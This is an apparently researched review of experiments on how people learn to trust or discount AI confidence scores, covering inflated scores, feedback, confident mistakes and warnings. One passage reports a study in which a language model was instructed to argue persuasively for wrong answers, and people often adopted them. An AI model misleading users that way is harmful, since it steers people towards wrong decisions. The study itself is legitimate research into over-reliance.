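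By the end, those who failed no longer trusted high scores, but their average w was about zero, which means they were ignoring the scores altogether. Successful learners had reached −2.15, which means they were treating high scores as low and low scores as high. If the people who failed were guessing, the successful learners must have been right about 84% of the time, nearly as often as people in the other conditions. The group's average of 69% therefore probably combines two very different results, and few people's accuracy may have been close to it.

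The successful learners also had a much higher learning rate for w after wrong claims, at 0.50 compared with 0.015 for the other group. The researchers had sorted people by how well they learned, so these rates describe the difference between the groups but don't explain it.

A reversed scale in a real AI would probably be even harder to notice. A user would need more than 300 outcomes to detect a correlation as weak as the −0.14 between Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence and its correctness, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect).

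### Why most inflated scores are harder to correct

The overconfident AI in the dots experiment was overconfident in an unusual way. The table shows how often its claims were right at each score, calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used to generate the scores.

| Displayed score | Share of claims that were right |
|---|---|
| 50% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 1% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 80% | 95% |
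| 90% | Nearly 100% |

This AI was underconfident at scores of 80% and above, so participants only had to learn that a score of 50% or 60% meant the claim was almost certainly wrong. They could do this by finding one cut-off, and most of the mistakes they made while looking for it were easy to learn from. Four wrong claims in a row at 60% would be enough for them to see that the score was too high.

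Most real scores give a much weaker signal. By the same statistical standards, a user would need about 20 outcomes to discover that an AI showing 90% is right only 70% of the time. If it shows 80% and is right 70% of the time, as in the photograph experiment, she would need about 110. These numbers assume that the score never changes and that she keeps an exact count. She would need more outcomes if the AI showed many different scores, unless she could apply what she learned at one score to the others, as participants in the dots experiment seem to have done.

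The reward for learning is also smaller when the scores are less informative. Take the earlier example of an AI that is right 70% of the time when it shows 90%, and 40% of the time when it shows 60%. A user who judges whether its answers are right, and takes both scores at face value, will accept every answer and be right 55% of the time. If she learns the true rates, she will reject the answers shown at 60% and be right 65% of the time. This ten-point gain is less than half the gain from correcting the scores in the dots experiment.

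### When users have an answer of their own

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested people who, unlike those in the dots experiment above, had real knowledge to weigh against the AI's claim. In each round, participants judged the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving and stated how sure they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. In the first experiment, 46 participants each worked with seven advisers, for 54 rounds per adviser.

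The researchers modelled the advisers on each participant's own results. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 points more confident on average, and another was equally accurate but 20 points less confident. Because the participants were overconfident, with an average confidence of 69% and an accuracy of 46%, the more confident adviser was overconfident by more than 40 points and the less confident one was roughly calibrated.

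Participants corrected for only part of the inflation. The study measured influence by how far they moved from their own answer towards the adviser's. The regression results imply that an extra 20 points of average confidence raised influence by the same amount as an extra 11 points of confidence on a single answer, so participants removed a little less than half of the inflation. An ideal user, simulated with a statistical model given the same information, would have removed about four fifths.

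More practice would probably not have closed the gap, because participants' behaviour had largely settled after the first third of the rounds with each adviser (about 18). They also did not rate the overconfident adviser as significantly more accurate than themselves, so they gave its confidence extra weight without believing it was better at the task.

In a second experiment with 43 people, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy and average confidence, and those of each adviser, before they started. Overall, their use of advice was no closer to the ideal. People seem to have had trouble applying what they knew to individual answers. This step was easy in the dots experiment because participants had only one number to consider.

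The incomplete correction did little harm here. With the overconfident adviser, participants' final accuracy was within about three points of the ideal, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The adviser was as accurate as they were, so moving too far towards its answer did not hurt their accuracy much. It would have done more harm if the adviser had been worse at the task as well as more confident.

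Participants also struggled to learn whether an adviser's confidence was informative. One adviser's confidence closely tracked its accuracy (a correlation of about 0.7), while another's was unrelated to it. After 54 rounds with feedback, participants did not rate the two advisers significantly differently on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. But they responded somewhat more to an adviser's confidence when it was more informative than their own, so they may have learned more than they could report.

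### Correcting for accuracy but not for confidence

People failed to correct for a constant bias in advisers' confidence even after watching 120 rounds, in an experiment where they believed the advisers were human. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched two advisers say whether an alien was in the left or right picture and mark their confidence on a sliding scale. Participants saw the right answer each time, and every 30 rounds they saw each adviser's number of correct answers and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures. The advisers disagreed on every bet, so participants had to choose between them.

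For half the participants, one adviser was calibrated and the other was equally accurate but overconfident by about 15 points. Someone who corrected for this would have chosen the overconfident adviser only when its confidence was more than 15 points higher. On average, participants chose whichever adviser was more confident and did not measurably discount the overconfident one. The estimated discount was 0.4 points (95% interval −2.3 to 3.2, where negative values mean favoring the overconfident adviser). Individuals varied widely, so some may have corrected for the bias while others did the opposite.

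The other half saw a calibrated adviser and an underconfident one. They should have favoured the underconfident adviser by 15 points, but instead favoured the calibrated one by about four. When asked which adviser they would rather work with in future, 77% chose the calibrated one, although both had been right equally often.

A comparison task showed that participants had been paying attention. When two advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, participants gave the more accurate one a head start of about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. They could therefore learn over 120 rounds which adviser was better and apply this to individual bets. They did not do the same when advisers differed in how they expressed confidence.

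One explanation is that correcting for accuracy takes a single judgment about which adviser is better, while correcting for overconfidence requires comparing an adviser's average confidence with its accuracy and then adjusting each new statement by the difference. Li and Steyvers may have found faster learning because their participants could skip these steps and look for a cut-off. Their participants also made a decision before each outcome and earned money for getting it right, while Stanciu and Fiser's participants learned by watching and received no feedback on their bets.

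Participants also had little incentive to correct the score, because using corrected confidence instead of stated confidence would have changed their choice on only about a third of the bets. Stanciu and Fiser had raised a similar objection to an experiment by Sah and colleagues in which participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs. The advisers in that experiment were always right or always wrong, so participants had nothing to gain from tracking an adviser's confidence from one photograph to the next.

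The result may not fully apply to AI scores. The sliding scale had only verbal labels, from "I don't know" to "Definitely right", and participants may not have read it as running evenly from 50% to 100%. People may also be more willing to believe that two humans use a scale differently than to believe that an AI's percentage is wrong.

### Learning without knowing who was right

Without outcome feedback, a user's main evidence about an AI is how often it agrees with her. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that she is right with probability a, that the AI is right with probability b, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

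a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b)

If a user is right 65% of the time and the AI shows 80% confidence, she should expect to agree with it on 59% of questions. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, they will agree on 56%, so a ten-point error in the score changes agreement by only three points. Without feedback, she would need about 1,700 questions to detect the error by the statistical standards used above, compared with about 110 with feedback.

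She would also need to know her own accuracy. If she is right 65% of the time but believes she is right 75% of the time, she will agree with a perfectly calibrated AI less often than she expects. If the AI shows 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, she would conclude from how often they agree that it is right only 68% of the time and that its scores are 12 points too high.

A user can also learn about the AI's accuracy from her confidence in her own answers. If she is sure of an answer and the AI disagrees, the AI is probably wrong, but she learns little from a disagreement on a question she finds hard. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) calls this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic and tests whether it can replace feedback.

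In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes held more dots, with help from four virtual advisers over 500 rounds. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Within each pair, one was always right when it said "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. All four said "I'm sure" equally often, so the experiment tested whether people notice how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether they notice a score that is too high overall.

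Half the participants received no feedback on individual rounds, yet they were still influenced more by accurate advisers and by those whose confidence was informative. Participants who received feedback also gave extra weight to "I'm sure" when it came from an adviser whose confidence was informative. Without feedback, this effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. The group without feedback seems to have learned which advisers to trust, but not reliably when to believe an adviser's confidence. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of feedback.

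The advisers' mistakes in that experiment were unrelated to the participants' own. In a second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separately varied the advisers' accuracy and their agreement with participants. Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who agreed with them as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on how much the advice influenced participants. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more than agreement did.

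Their third experiment compared three advisers that were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, differing only in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser that tended to agree when they were already sure. With feedback, they preferred the one that tended to agree when they were unsure, which gave them more new information. An AI that makes the same mistakes as its users could therefore seem reliable as long as nobody checks its answers.

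People judge an AI partly by how often it agrees with answers they are confident in. Lu and Yin had 301 people predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from one of three AI models. All three models were right on 70% of the first 20 cases, but one matched most people's confident answers on 40% of those cases, another on 70% and the third on all of them. On the next ten cases, where all three gave identical advice, people who had seen the most agreement switched to the AI's answer more often than those who had seen the least. They also followed its wrong advice more often.

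In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Participants' reliance then depended on that figure and no longer clearly on how much they had agreed with the model. Even one summary of past results can replace the agreement heuristic, but people can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether the individual confidence scores are inflated.

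Agreement had a weaker effect in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), where it had only a limited influence on how people used an algorithm's recommendations. It made them more confident in their own predictions only when they received no outcome feedback.

Conversation does not seem to make up for missing feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. With feedback after each conversation, people adopted a consistently right model's answer 67% of the time and a consistently wrong model's answer 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to distrust the consistently wrong model.

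These experiments varied the model's accuracy, not its displayed confidence. But if people cannot tell without feedback that an AI is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice that its scores are ten points too high. This fits the photograph experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), where only 26% of participants who used the overconfident AI without feedback recognised that it was overconfident.

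Even after feedback, people were easy to persuade on questions they were unsure about. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and participants learned each time that it was wrong. On a fifth question, chosen because they had little confidence in their own answer, 61% still adopted the model's answer.

Most people who consult an AI are in a harder position than these participants, because they tend to ask about things they don't know and rarely learn the right answer straight away. Someone who follows its advice on diet or investments may wait months for a result and still not know whether the advice caused it.

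## What do a few confident mistakes do to later reliance?

Five confident mistakes in a row can make people cautious about an AI for the rest of a session, even after its confidence is reliable again. In the main experiment on this question, people who saw five such mistakes could, by the end, tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as people who saw none, but they bet about a fifth less on their judgments.

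### Five mistakes in a betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed each participant 60 questions with an AI's answers and confidence scores. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to ten cents on that judgment. They then learned whether the AI was right, and won or lost the bet. The researchers had first tried real trivia questions, but some participants looked up the answers. They then invented questions that lacked a key fact, such as which painting was found in a hidden vault in 2020, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

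A control group of 39 people saw ordinary questions throughout. A second group of 30 people saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. A third group of 40 people saw five right answers in the same place, with 10% to 40% confidence.

The table shows how often the AI was right on ordinary questions, calculated from the recipe that generated the scores.

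| Displayed score | Share of ordinary answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 20% to 45% | 0% |
| 45% to 55% | 67% |
| 55% to 85% | 100% |

Dhuliawala and colleagues call these scores calibrated, but the scores were too low on average, at about 57% for an AI that was right 70% of the time. They were useful because they separated right answers from wrong ones well. Someone who accepted every answer shown at 45% or more and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly.

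Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only 20% of participants judged the first confident mistake correctly, and the average bet on that question was eight cents. By question 35, 85% judged correctly, but the average bet was only six cents. Participants who saw the mistakes bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the control group, and after the mistakes they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the control group.

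The paper also reports that the group judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89% in the control group, but this gap overstates the lasting damage. The 78% probably includes the mistakes themselves, since other figures in the paper show that the group's accuracy was 86% to 90% after them. If both averages cover all 60 questions, the group was right on about 55% of the first 18 questions and about 88% of the rest, compared with about 82% and 92% for the control group. Most of the gap would then come from the mistakes and the few questions around them.

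The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), barely reflects these mistakes. The paper reports almost the same ECE for every group, between 0.28% and 0.30%. The percent signs must be an error, because the paper's procedure implies an ECE of roughly 0.25. Under that procedure, adding five confident mistakes slightly lowers the ECE, because the AI was underconfident at high scores and a few wrong answers there bring its accuracy closer to the confidence it shows. A developer who monitored only ECE would have missed a run of errors that cut users' later earnings by almost a quarter.

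### Caution or confusion?

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes from one to nine, with 27 to 39 people in each group. In the table, "earlier" covers questions up to the 40th, apparently starting from the 19th, and "later" covers the last 20.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, earlier | Average bet, later | Correct judgments, earlier | Correct judgments, later | Earnings per question |
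|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

After five mistakes, what lasted was caution more than confusion. Participants' later judgments were within two points of the control group's, and close to the 91% that the best simple rule would achieve, yet their bets were 1.5 cents lower. If bets are unrelated to whether a judgment is right, expected earnings per question are

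earnings = bet · (2 · accuracy − 1)

On the last 20 questions, this gives 5.7 cents for the control group and 4.2 cents for the five-mistake group. If the five-mistake group had bet as much as the control group, it would have earned 5.4 cents, so smaller bets account for about four fifths of the 1.5-cent difference.

The other groups' results differ somewhat. Their later accuracy was four to ten points below the control group's. Among everyone who saw at least one confident mistake, later accuracy averaged about 86%. For this combined group, smaller bets account for only about half of the later loss, and poorer judgment accounts for the other half.

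Some of the differences between groups are probably noise, since three mistakes are unlikely to harm later judgment more than nine. The three-mistake group's earnings also seem high for its accuracy. The formula gives about 3.9 cents per question for that group's bets and accuracy, but the paper reports 5.0. For every other group, the formula comes within 0.4 cents of the reported figure. Either these participants were unusually good at betting more when they were right, or one of the published numbers is wrong.

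People in the groups with five or more mistakes did recover in a similar way. Between the earlier and later questions, their accuracy rose by 4 points after five mistakes, 6 after seven and 12 after nine, while their average bets changed by no more than 0.2 cents. They relearned how to read the scores but did not become more willing to bet on their reading.

After a single mistake, bets fell by an estimated 0.5 cents, a drop that could easily be due to chance. They fell by 1.4 cents after five mistakes, and more mistakes did not reduce them further.

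Participants bet on their own judgment, so a smaller bet does not necessarily mean less trust in the AI. Someone who was sure that the AI was wrong could bet ten cents against it. Bet size reflects how sure people were that they could interpret the score and how much they disliked losing. Someone who cared only about expected earnings would bet the full ten cents whenever she thought her judgment was more likely right than wrong, but even the control group bet far less than that.

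The researchers' predictive models also suggest that people's judgments and bets responded to different things. A model that used only the current score correctly predicted 81.8% of the time whether a participant would accept the AI's answer. Adding the participant's history raised this to only 82.8%, or 85.0% with a neural network that tracked the order of events. For bets, adding the history reduced the average prediction error from 2.9 cents to 2.0, or 1.8 with the neural network. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that past interactions are key to predicting trust. But the most useful piece of history was the participant's average previous bet, which partly reflects how cautious that person was from the start.

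The "long-term" effect was also measured over only a few minutes. The whole experiment took 6.7 minutes on average, so the 45 questions after the mistakes took about five. The experiment shows that people can stay cautious through dozens of good answers, but it didn't test whether they are still cautious the next day.

### Confident mistakes in words

Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with verbal confidence. They recruited 75 new participants, 25 in each of three groups, and showed them an AI's answers about obscure capital cities over 50 rounds. Unlike the people in the earlier test, these participants saw whole answers and learned each time whether the AI was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and kept the same score if they chose to look the answer up. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so always relying or never relying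 would gain nothing overall.

For the calibrated group, every right answer came with a strengthener and every wrong one with a weakener. In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners, and the underconfident group saw five right answers with weakeners. The last 30 rounds followed the calibrated pattern for everyone.

| Group | Correct decisions, first 20 rounds | Correct decisions, last 30 rounds |
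|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

The calibrated group made the correct decision 97% of the time over all 50 rounds. People in the overconfident group relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers.

The later 86% seems to reflect excessive caution. The last 30 rounds contained 15 right answers with strengtheners and 15 wrong ones with weakeners. The overconfident group relied on about 9% of answers with weakeners. If that rate also held in the last 30 rounds, the group must have turned down about 19% of the 15 right answers, or roughly three. They had nothing to gain by looking these up, because every answer with a strengthener was now right. The average doesn't show whether everyone turned down a few or a minority turned down nearly all of them.

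Zhou and colleagues also conclude that confident mistakes changed how people read doubtful wording. They report that the overconfident group relied on weakeners 9% of the time, compared with 3% in what they call the control setting. That 3% must come from the calibrated group, because people in the earlier test without feedback relied on weakeners 9.5% of the time. The calibrated group began at about 7% and fell to nearly 1% after 20 rounds. Weakeners may therefore have discouraged reliance in the overconfident group as much as they did without feedback. A simpler reading is that the confident mistakes kept people from learning that a weakener always meant a wrong answer.

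All these figures come from small groups, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those removed may have been trying but were the most confused by the confident mistakes, in which case the published results understate the damage.

### Are hesitant right answers less harmful?

Both experiments suggest that people recover more easily from hesitant right answers than from confident wrong ones, but the size of the difference depends on the task. In the capital-cities experiment, the underconfident group recovered fully. In the betting game, people who had seen five hesitant right answers later earned 4.2 cents per question, only slightly more than the 4.0 cents earned by those who had seen five confident mistakes.

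Dhuliawala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hesitant right answers reduce trust less than confident mistakes do. They base this on participants' bets, but they compared the hesitant group's bets with the control group's, not with those of people who had seen confident mistakes. Measured in money, the hesitant answers did more than four fifths as much harm as the confident mistakes.

The rules of the two games may explain why the results differ. In the betting game, a participant lost her bet if she judged a correct but hesitant answer to be wrong, just as she did if she accepted a confident mistake. In the capital-city game, there was no penalty for looking up a correct answer. The underconfident group also had little to relearn, because strengtheners had been reliable from the start and looking up every doubtful answer remained a good policy. The overconfident group had to start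 trusting strengtheners again, at the risk of losing points.

The capital-city game is more like asking a chatbot a question that is easy to check, although real checking takes time. In other situations, rejecting a right answer has serious consequences, and the betting game is closer to those. For example, a doctor who dismisses a correct but hesitant diagnosis may do as much harm as one who accepts a confident but wrong one.

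### Does distrust spread to other tasks?

Confident mistakes on one type of question also reduce bets on another. In another experiment, with 62 people, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and maths questions and labelled each with its type. The confident mistakes were all in trivia for half the participants and all in maths for the other half. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on the type of question with the mistakes and by 0.53 cents on the other type. More than half of the drop carried over, although people did distinguish between the two types.

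Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied the same question without displayed confidence. They had 240 people do three tasks of ten questions each, in random order, with one simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants decided whether to let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

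People who ended one task with a higher opinion of the AI also began the next with a higher one. For each ten-point difference in final estimates, starting estimates for the next task differed by three points, or just over four in a simpler analysis. Some of this may reflect personality, because an optimist will give high estimates before and after any task. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task is better evidence, since the random order of tasks made it independent of anyone's optimism. That accuracy on its own predicted the next starting estimate, so at least some of the carry-over came from experience.

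Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task, so they count any carry-over as irrational. That standard is too strict for most real systems, because a single model often produces the answers and confidence scores for every topic. A confident mistake in maths is therefore some evidence about the model's scores in trivia. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the model's calibration on one task is related to its calibration on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was well calibrated on police crash reports, but its Ultra version was far too confident about geometry conjectures. A user who distrusted the model's confidence on every task because of the geometry result would lose a useful guide to its answers on the crash reports.

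Carry-over can also make a user too trusting. If she first uses an AI on tasks where its confidence is accurate, she may keep trusting its confidence on a task where it is inaccurate. No experiment seems to have tested this with displayed confidence.

### Fast learning and slow recovery

These results conflict less than they seem to with the fast learning in Li and Steyvers's experiment, where people ended up judging 87% of a steadily overconfident AI's claims correctly. By the same measure, people in the betting game judged 90% of the later answers correctly after the AI's five confident mistakes. The size of their bets did not recover, but Li and Steyvers could not have observed such caution because they paid a fixed cent for every correct judgment.

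The remaining difference makes sense if people learn about a steady bias and a run of errors in different ways. A user can correct for a steady bias with a rule, such as "ignore anything below 75%", and each new outcome helps her find and then confirm that rule. After a run of errors stops, she can't tell from good answers whether the fault is gone for good or will come back later, because she would expect good answers in either case.

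Suppose a user handles this uncertainty by counting how often answers with high scores have been right. In the betting game, about 26% of ordinary answers had scores of 70% or more, and all of these were right. By question 40, a user who had seen five confident mistakes would have seen about nine right answers and five wrong ones with such scores, a success rate of 65%, which would rise to 74% by question 60. She would judge these answers to be right, because that is more likely than not. But she would be much less sure than someone in the control group, so her judgments would recover before her bets did.

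This simple account also roughly predicts how long judgments take to recover. After nine mistakes, the user would keep rejecting answers with high scores until about question 44, when the right ones would start to outnumber the wrong ones. The table compares this user's accuracy with the actual results.

| Confident mistakes | Counting user, earlier | Participants, earlier | Counting user, later | Participants, later |
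|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 86% | 91% | 90% |
| 7 | 72% | 80% | 91% | 86% |
| 9 | 65% | 72% | 86% | 84% |

The calculation matches the results well for one that wasn't adjusted to fit them, but it misses some of them. Participants recovered somewhat sooner than the counting user, perhaps because they gave recent answers more weight. Counting also doesn't explain why people bet no less after nine mistakes than after five, or why accuracy was lower than in the control group after only one or three mistakes.

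A more sophisticated user would notice that the mistakes came together. She would then ask how likely a new run is to begin. If h is the chance that it begins with the next question, the chance that an answer with a high score is wrong is

P(wrong | high score) = h / (h + (1 − h) · 0.26)

By the end of the game she has seen one run begin in about 55 ordinary questions. Adding one to the count of each outcome, a standard way to estimate the chance of a rare event, gives h = 2/57, or 3.5%. The high-scoring answer then has about a 12% chance of being wrong. This is much lower than the counting user's 26%, but higher than zero, which would be correct if the fault never returned.

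Whether a 12% risk justifies caution depends on how bad it is to be wrong. In the betting game, a 12% risk gives someone who cares only about expected earnings no reason to bet less. But if accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to check it, checking is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%. Continued caution after a run of confident mistakes can therefore be reasonable, even if the AI makes no more of them. An experimenter who knows that the fault is gone may see this caution as irrational distrust, even though the user has no way of knowing that the fault is gone.

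Research on other kinds of automation also suggests that people who see a failure come to expect more. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) tracked people's trust from one intersection to the next as they used imperfect automation. Trust usually fell sharply when people saw that the automation could fail. It rose again while the automation worked reliably, but by less than when they first built it up, which the paper attributes to people knowing that errors were possible. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews older experiments, including work from 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. This imbalance could keep people cautious even if they don't expect the fault to return.

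A general slowness to change one's mind can't on its own explain why five mistakes affected bets more than the 45 ordinary answers that followed. Biswas and colleagues did find that participants changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required, given how much weight they said they would put on a single outcome. But slow updating should soften the effect of a few mistakes as well as delay recovery from them.

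Mistakes do not always have such lasting effects. The control group in the betting game saw about 18 wrong answers in 60 questions, all with confidence scores of 55% or lower, and its bets still rose slightly towards the end. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also found only a modest fall in reliance, in an experiment without displayed confidence. Each of 577 participants saw an AI make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on tasks that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If participants had valued the AI only by the success rates they had seen, the bids would have fallen by about 20 cents rather than six, though success also depended on how well they wrote their instructions.

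Whether the AI had failed on simple or complex diagrams also made no significant difference to the bids. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a system with odd weaknesses if they can predict those weaknesses. That would fit the contrast between a steady bias and a run of errors, but Anthis and colleagues did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn.

People may react even less when they only suspect a mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, looked at cases where the AI contradicted a belief that a participant was almost sure of and the participant barely changed it. On the next task, participants were only 0.7 percentage points less likely to revise their belief, after adjusting for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, and this difference could be due to chance. These participants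 may not have known whether the AI was wrong, whereas those in the betting game found out every time.

To test whether people stay cautious because they expect the fault to return, researchers could give three groups the same five confident mistakes in a game like Dhuliawala and colleagues'. Two groups would see the mistakes in a row, as before, and one of these would then learn that engineers had found and fixed the fault. The third group would see the mistakes spread over all 60 questions. Everyone would judge each answer, bet on that judgment and estimate the chance that the AI was right.

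If the second group's bets returned to the control group's level while the first group's stayed low, the caution would come from expecting more mistakes. If both groups' bets stayed low, and the second group believed the explanation, the mistakes would have left an aversion beyond that expectation. Comparing the first and third groups at the end would show whether people notice that mistakes come in runs. People who only count mistakes would be equally wary in either group, but people who recognise a run should be less wary once it has been over for a while. Bringing everyone back a few days later would show whether the caution lasts longer than five minutes, the longest anyone has measured it.

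## Do warnings, feedback or a different display protect users?

Warning people that an AI is overconfident makes them accept less of its wrong advice. But in the main experiment, they also rejected more of its correct advice, so their decisions were hardly more accurate than without the warning. Correcting the same AI's confidence scores before people saw them worked much better.

### Telling people which way the score errs

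*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also tested a warning and feedback together. In this experiment, 126 new participants sorted photographs by city, each with one of the same three AIs. All three AIs were right 70% of the time, but their average confidence scores were 60%, 70% and 80%. Before ten practice photographs, participants read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and ticked a box to confirm they understood. During practice they learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw their own accuracy and the AI's. They then judged 30 photographs without feedback, as in the first experiment.

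The share of participants who identified the overconfident AI as overconfident rose from 26% to 74%, and the share who identified the underconfident one as underconfident rose from 29% to 76%. About a quarter still got it wrong, which may be more surprising than the rise, since participants had read the answer a few minutes earlier.

The table compares the two experiments. As before, the misuse rate is probably the share of switches that went to wrong answers, and the numbers of answers corrected and given up are calculated from the published rates.

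| AI and help given | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Wrong answers corrected, per person | Right answers given up, per person | Rise in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, no help | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Overconfident, warning and feedback | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Underconfident, no help | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
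| Underconfident, warning and feedback | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Calibrated, no help | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 |
| Calibrated, told so, with feedback | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 |

With the overconfident AI, the warning and feedback halved the number of right answers that people gave up. But people also corrected 1.5 fewer wrong answers each, which cancelled most of the benefit. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the warning and feedback and 7.2 points without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A perfect remedy should have closed the gap with the calibrated group, because the AI's answers were equally good. The warning and feedback closed only about a sixth of that gap.

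The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −2.4 to 4.0 points, so a substantial benefit remains possible. The comparison is also between two experiments that recruited participants separately. The calibrated groups behaved almost identically in both, which makes it less likely that the two sets of participants differed.

### How distrust spread from the scores to the answers

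Li and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI's confidence scores and, separately, its predictions. With the overconfident AI, the warning and feedback lowered trust in the scores from 4.9 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, which was reasonable. But trust in the predictions fell about as much, from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Participants who trusted the scores less also tended to trust the predictions less (a correlation of 0.65), and those who trusted the predictions less rejected more correct advice.

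For the overconfident AI, the example in the warning may be a simpler explanation. It described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a displayed confidence of 80% would get 60%. That is lower than the 65% accuracy people achieve alone, so they would have little reason to follow the AI.

This can't explain the results for the underconfident AI. Participants read that it was right more often than its scores implied, which should have led them to follow it more. Instead, their trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, and they adopted its answers only slightly more often than people without the warning. The two warned groups adopted answers at almost the same rate, 45% and 46%, although one saw scores 20 points higher than the other. People seem to have rightly stopped responding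 to the general level of the scores, but they also seem to have taken either warning as a sign that the AI was faulty.

Everyone in the second experiment received both the statement and the feedback, so their effects cannot be separated. The statement probably accounts for most of the improvement in recognition, because ten outcomes are far too few for people to detect a ten-point error. Li and Steyvers found that feedback alone can teach people to correct a score, but their participants had 50 rounds of feedback and much more informative scores. It is less clear what lowered trust in the predictions. The calibrated group kept its trust after seeing the AI make the same number of mistakes, but it had also read a reassuring statement, which may have offset the effect of the mistakes.

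Li and colleagues recommend teaching users that an AI's confidence and its accuracy are different things, but they did not test this. A more direct warning would state the correction, such as "when this AI shows 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time", so that users don't have to work out how much to discount the displayed confidence.

General warnings have a similar drawback. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars in which they had to count the beans or sweets. Participants answered alone, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong. They saw either plain advice, advice with a disclaimer urging them to check it, advice with the uncertain words highlighted, or guidance without a direct answer. The three measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly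 by reducing reliance in general. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between their own answer and the AI's, and only on the logic questions. Participants also tended to gain more confidence after choosing wrongly than after choosing rightly, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which measure worked.

### Stepping in when trust is too high or too low

A permanent warning affects people who already distrust the AI as well as those who trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason instead varied the help according to how much each participant had said they trusted the AI, from 0 to 10, after the previous question. Doctors in their study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

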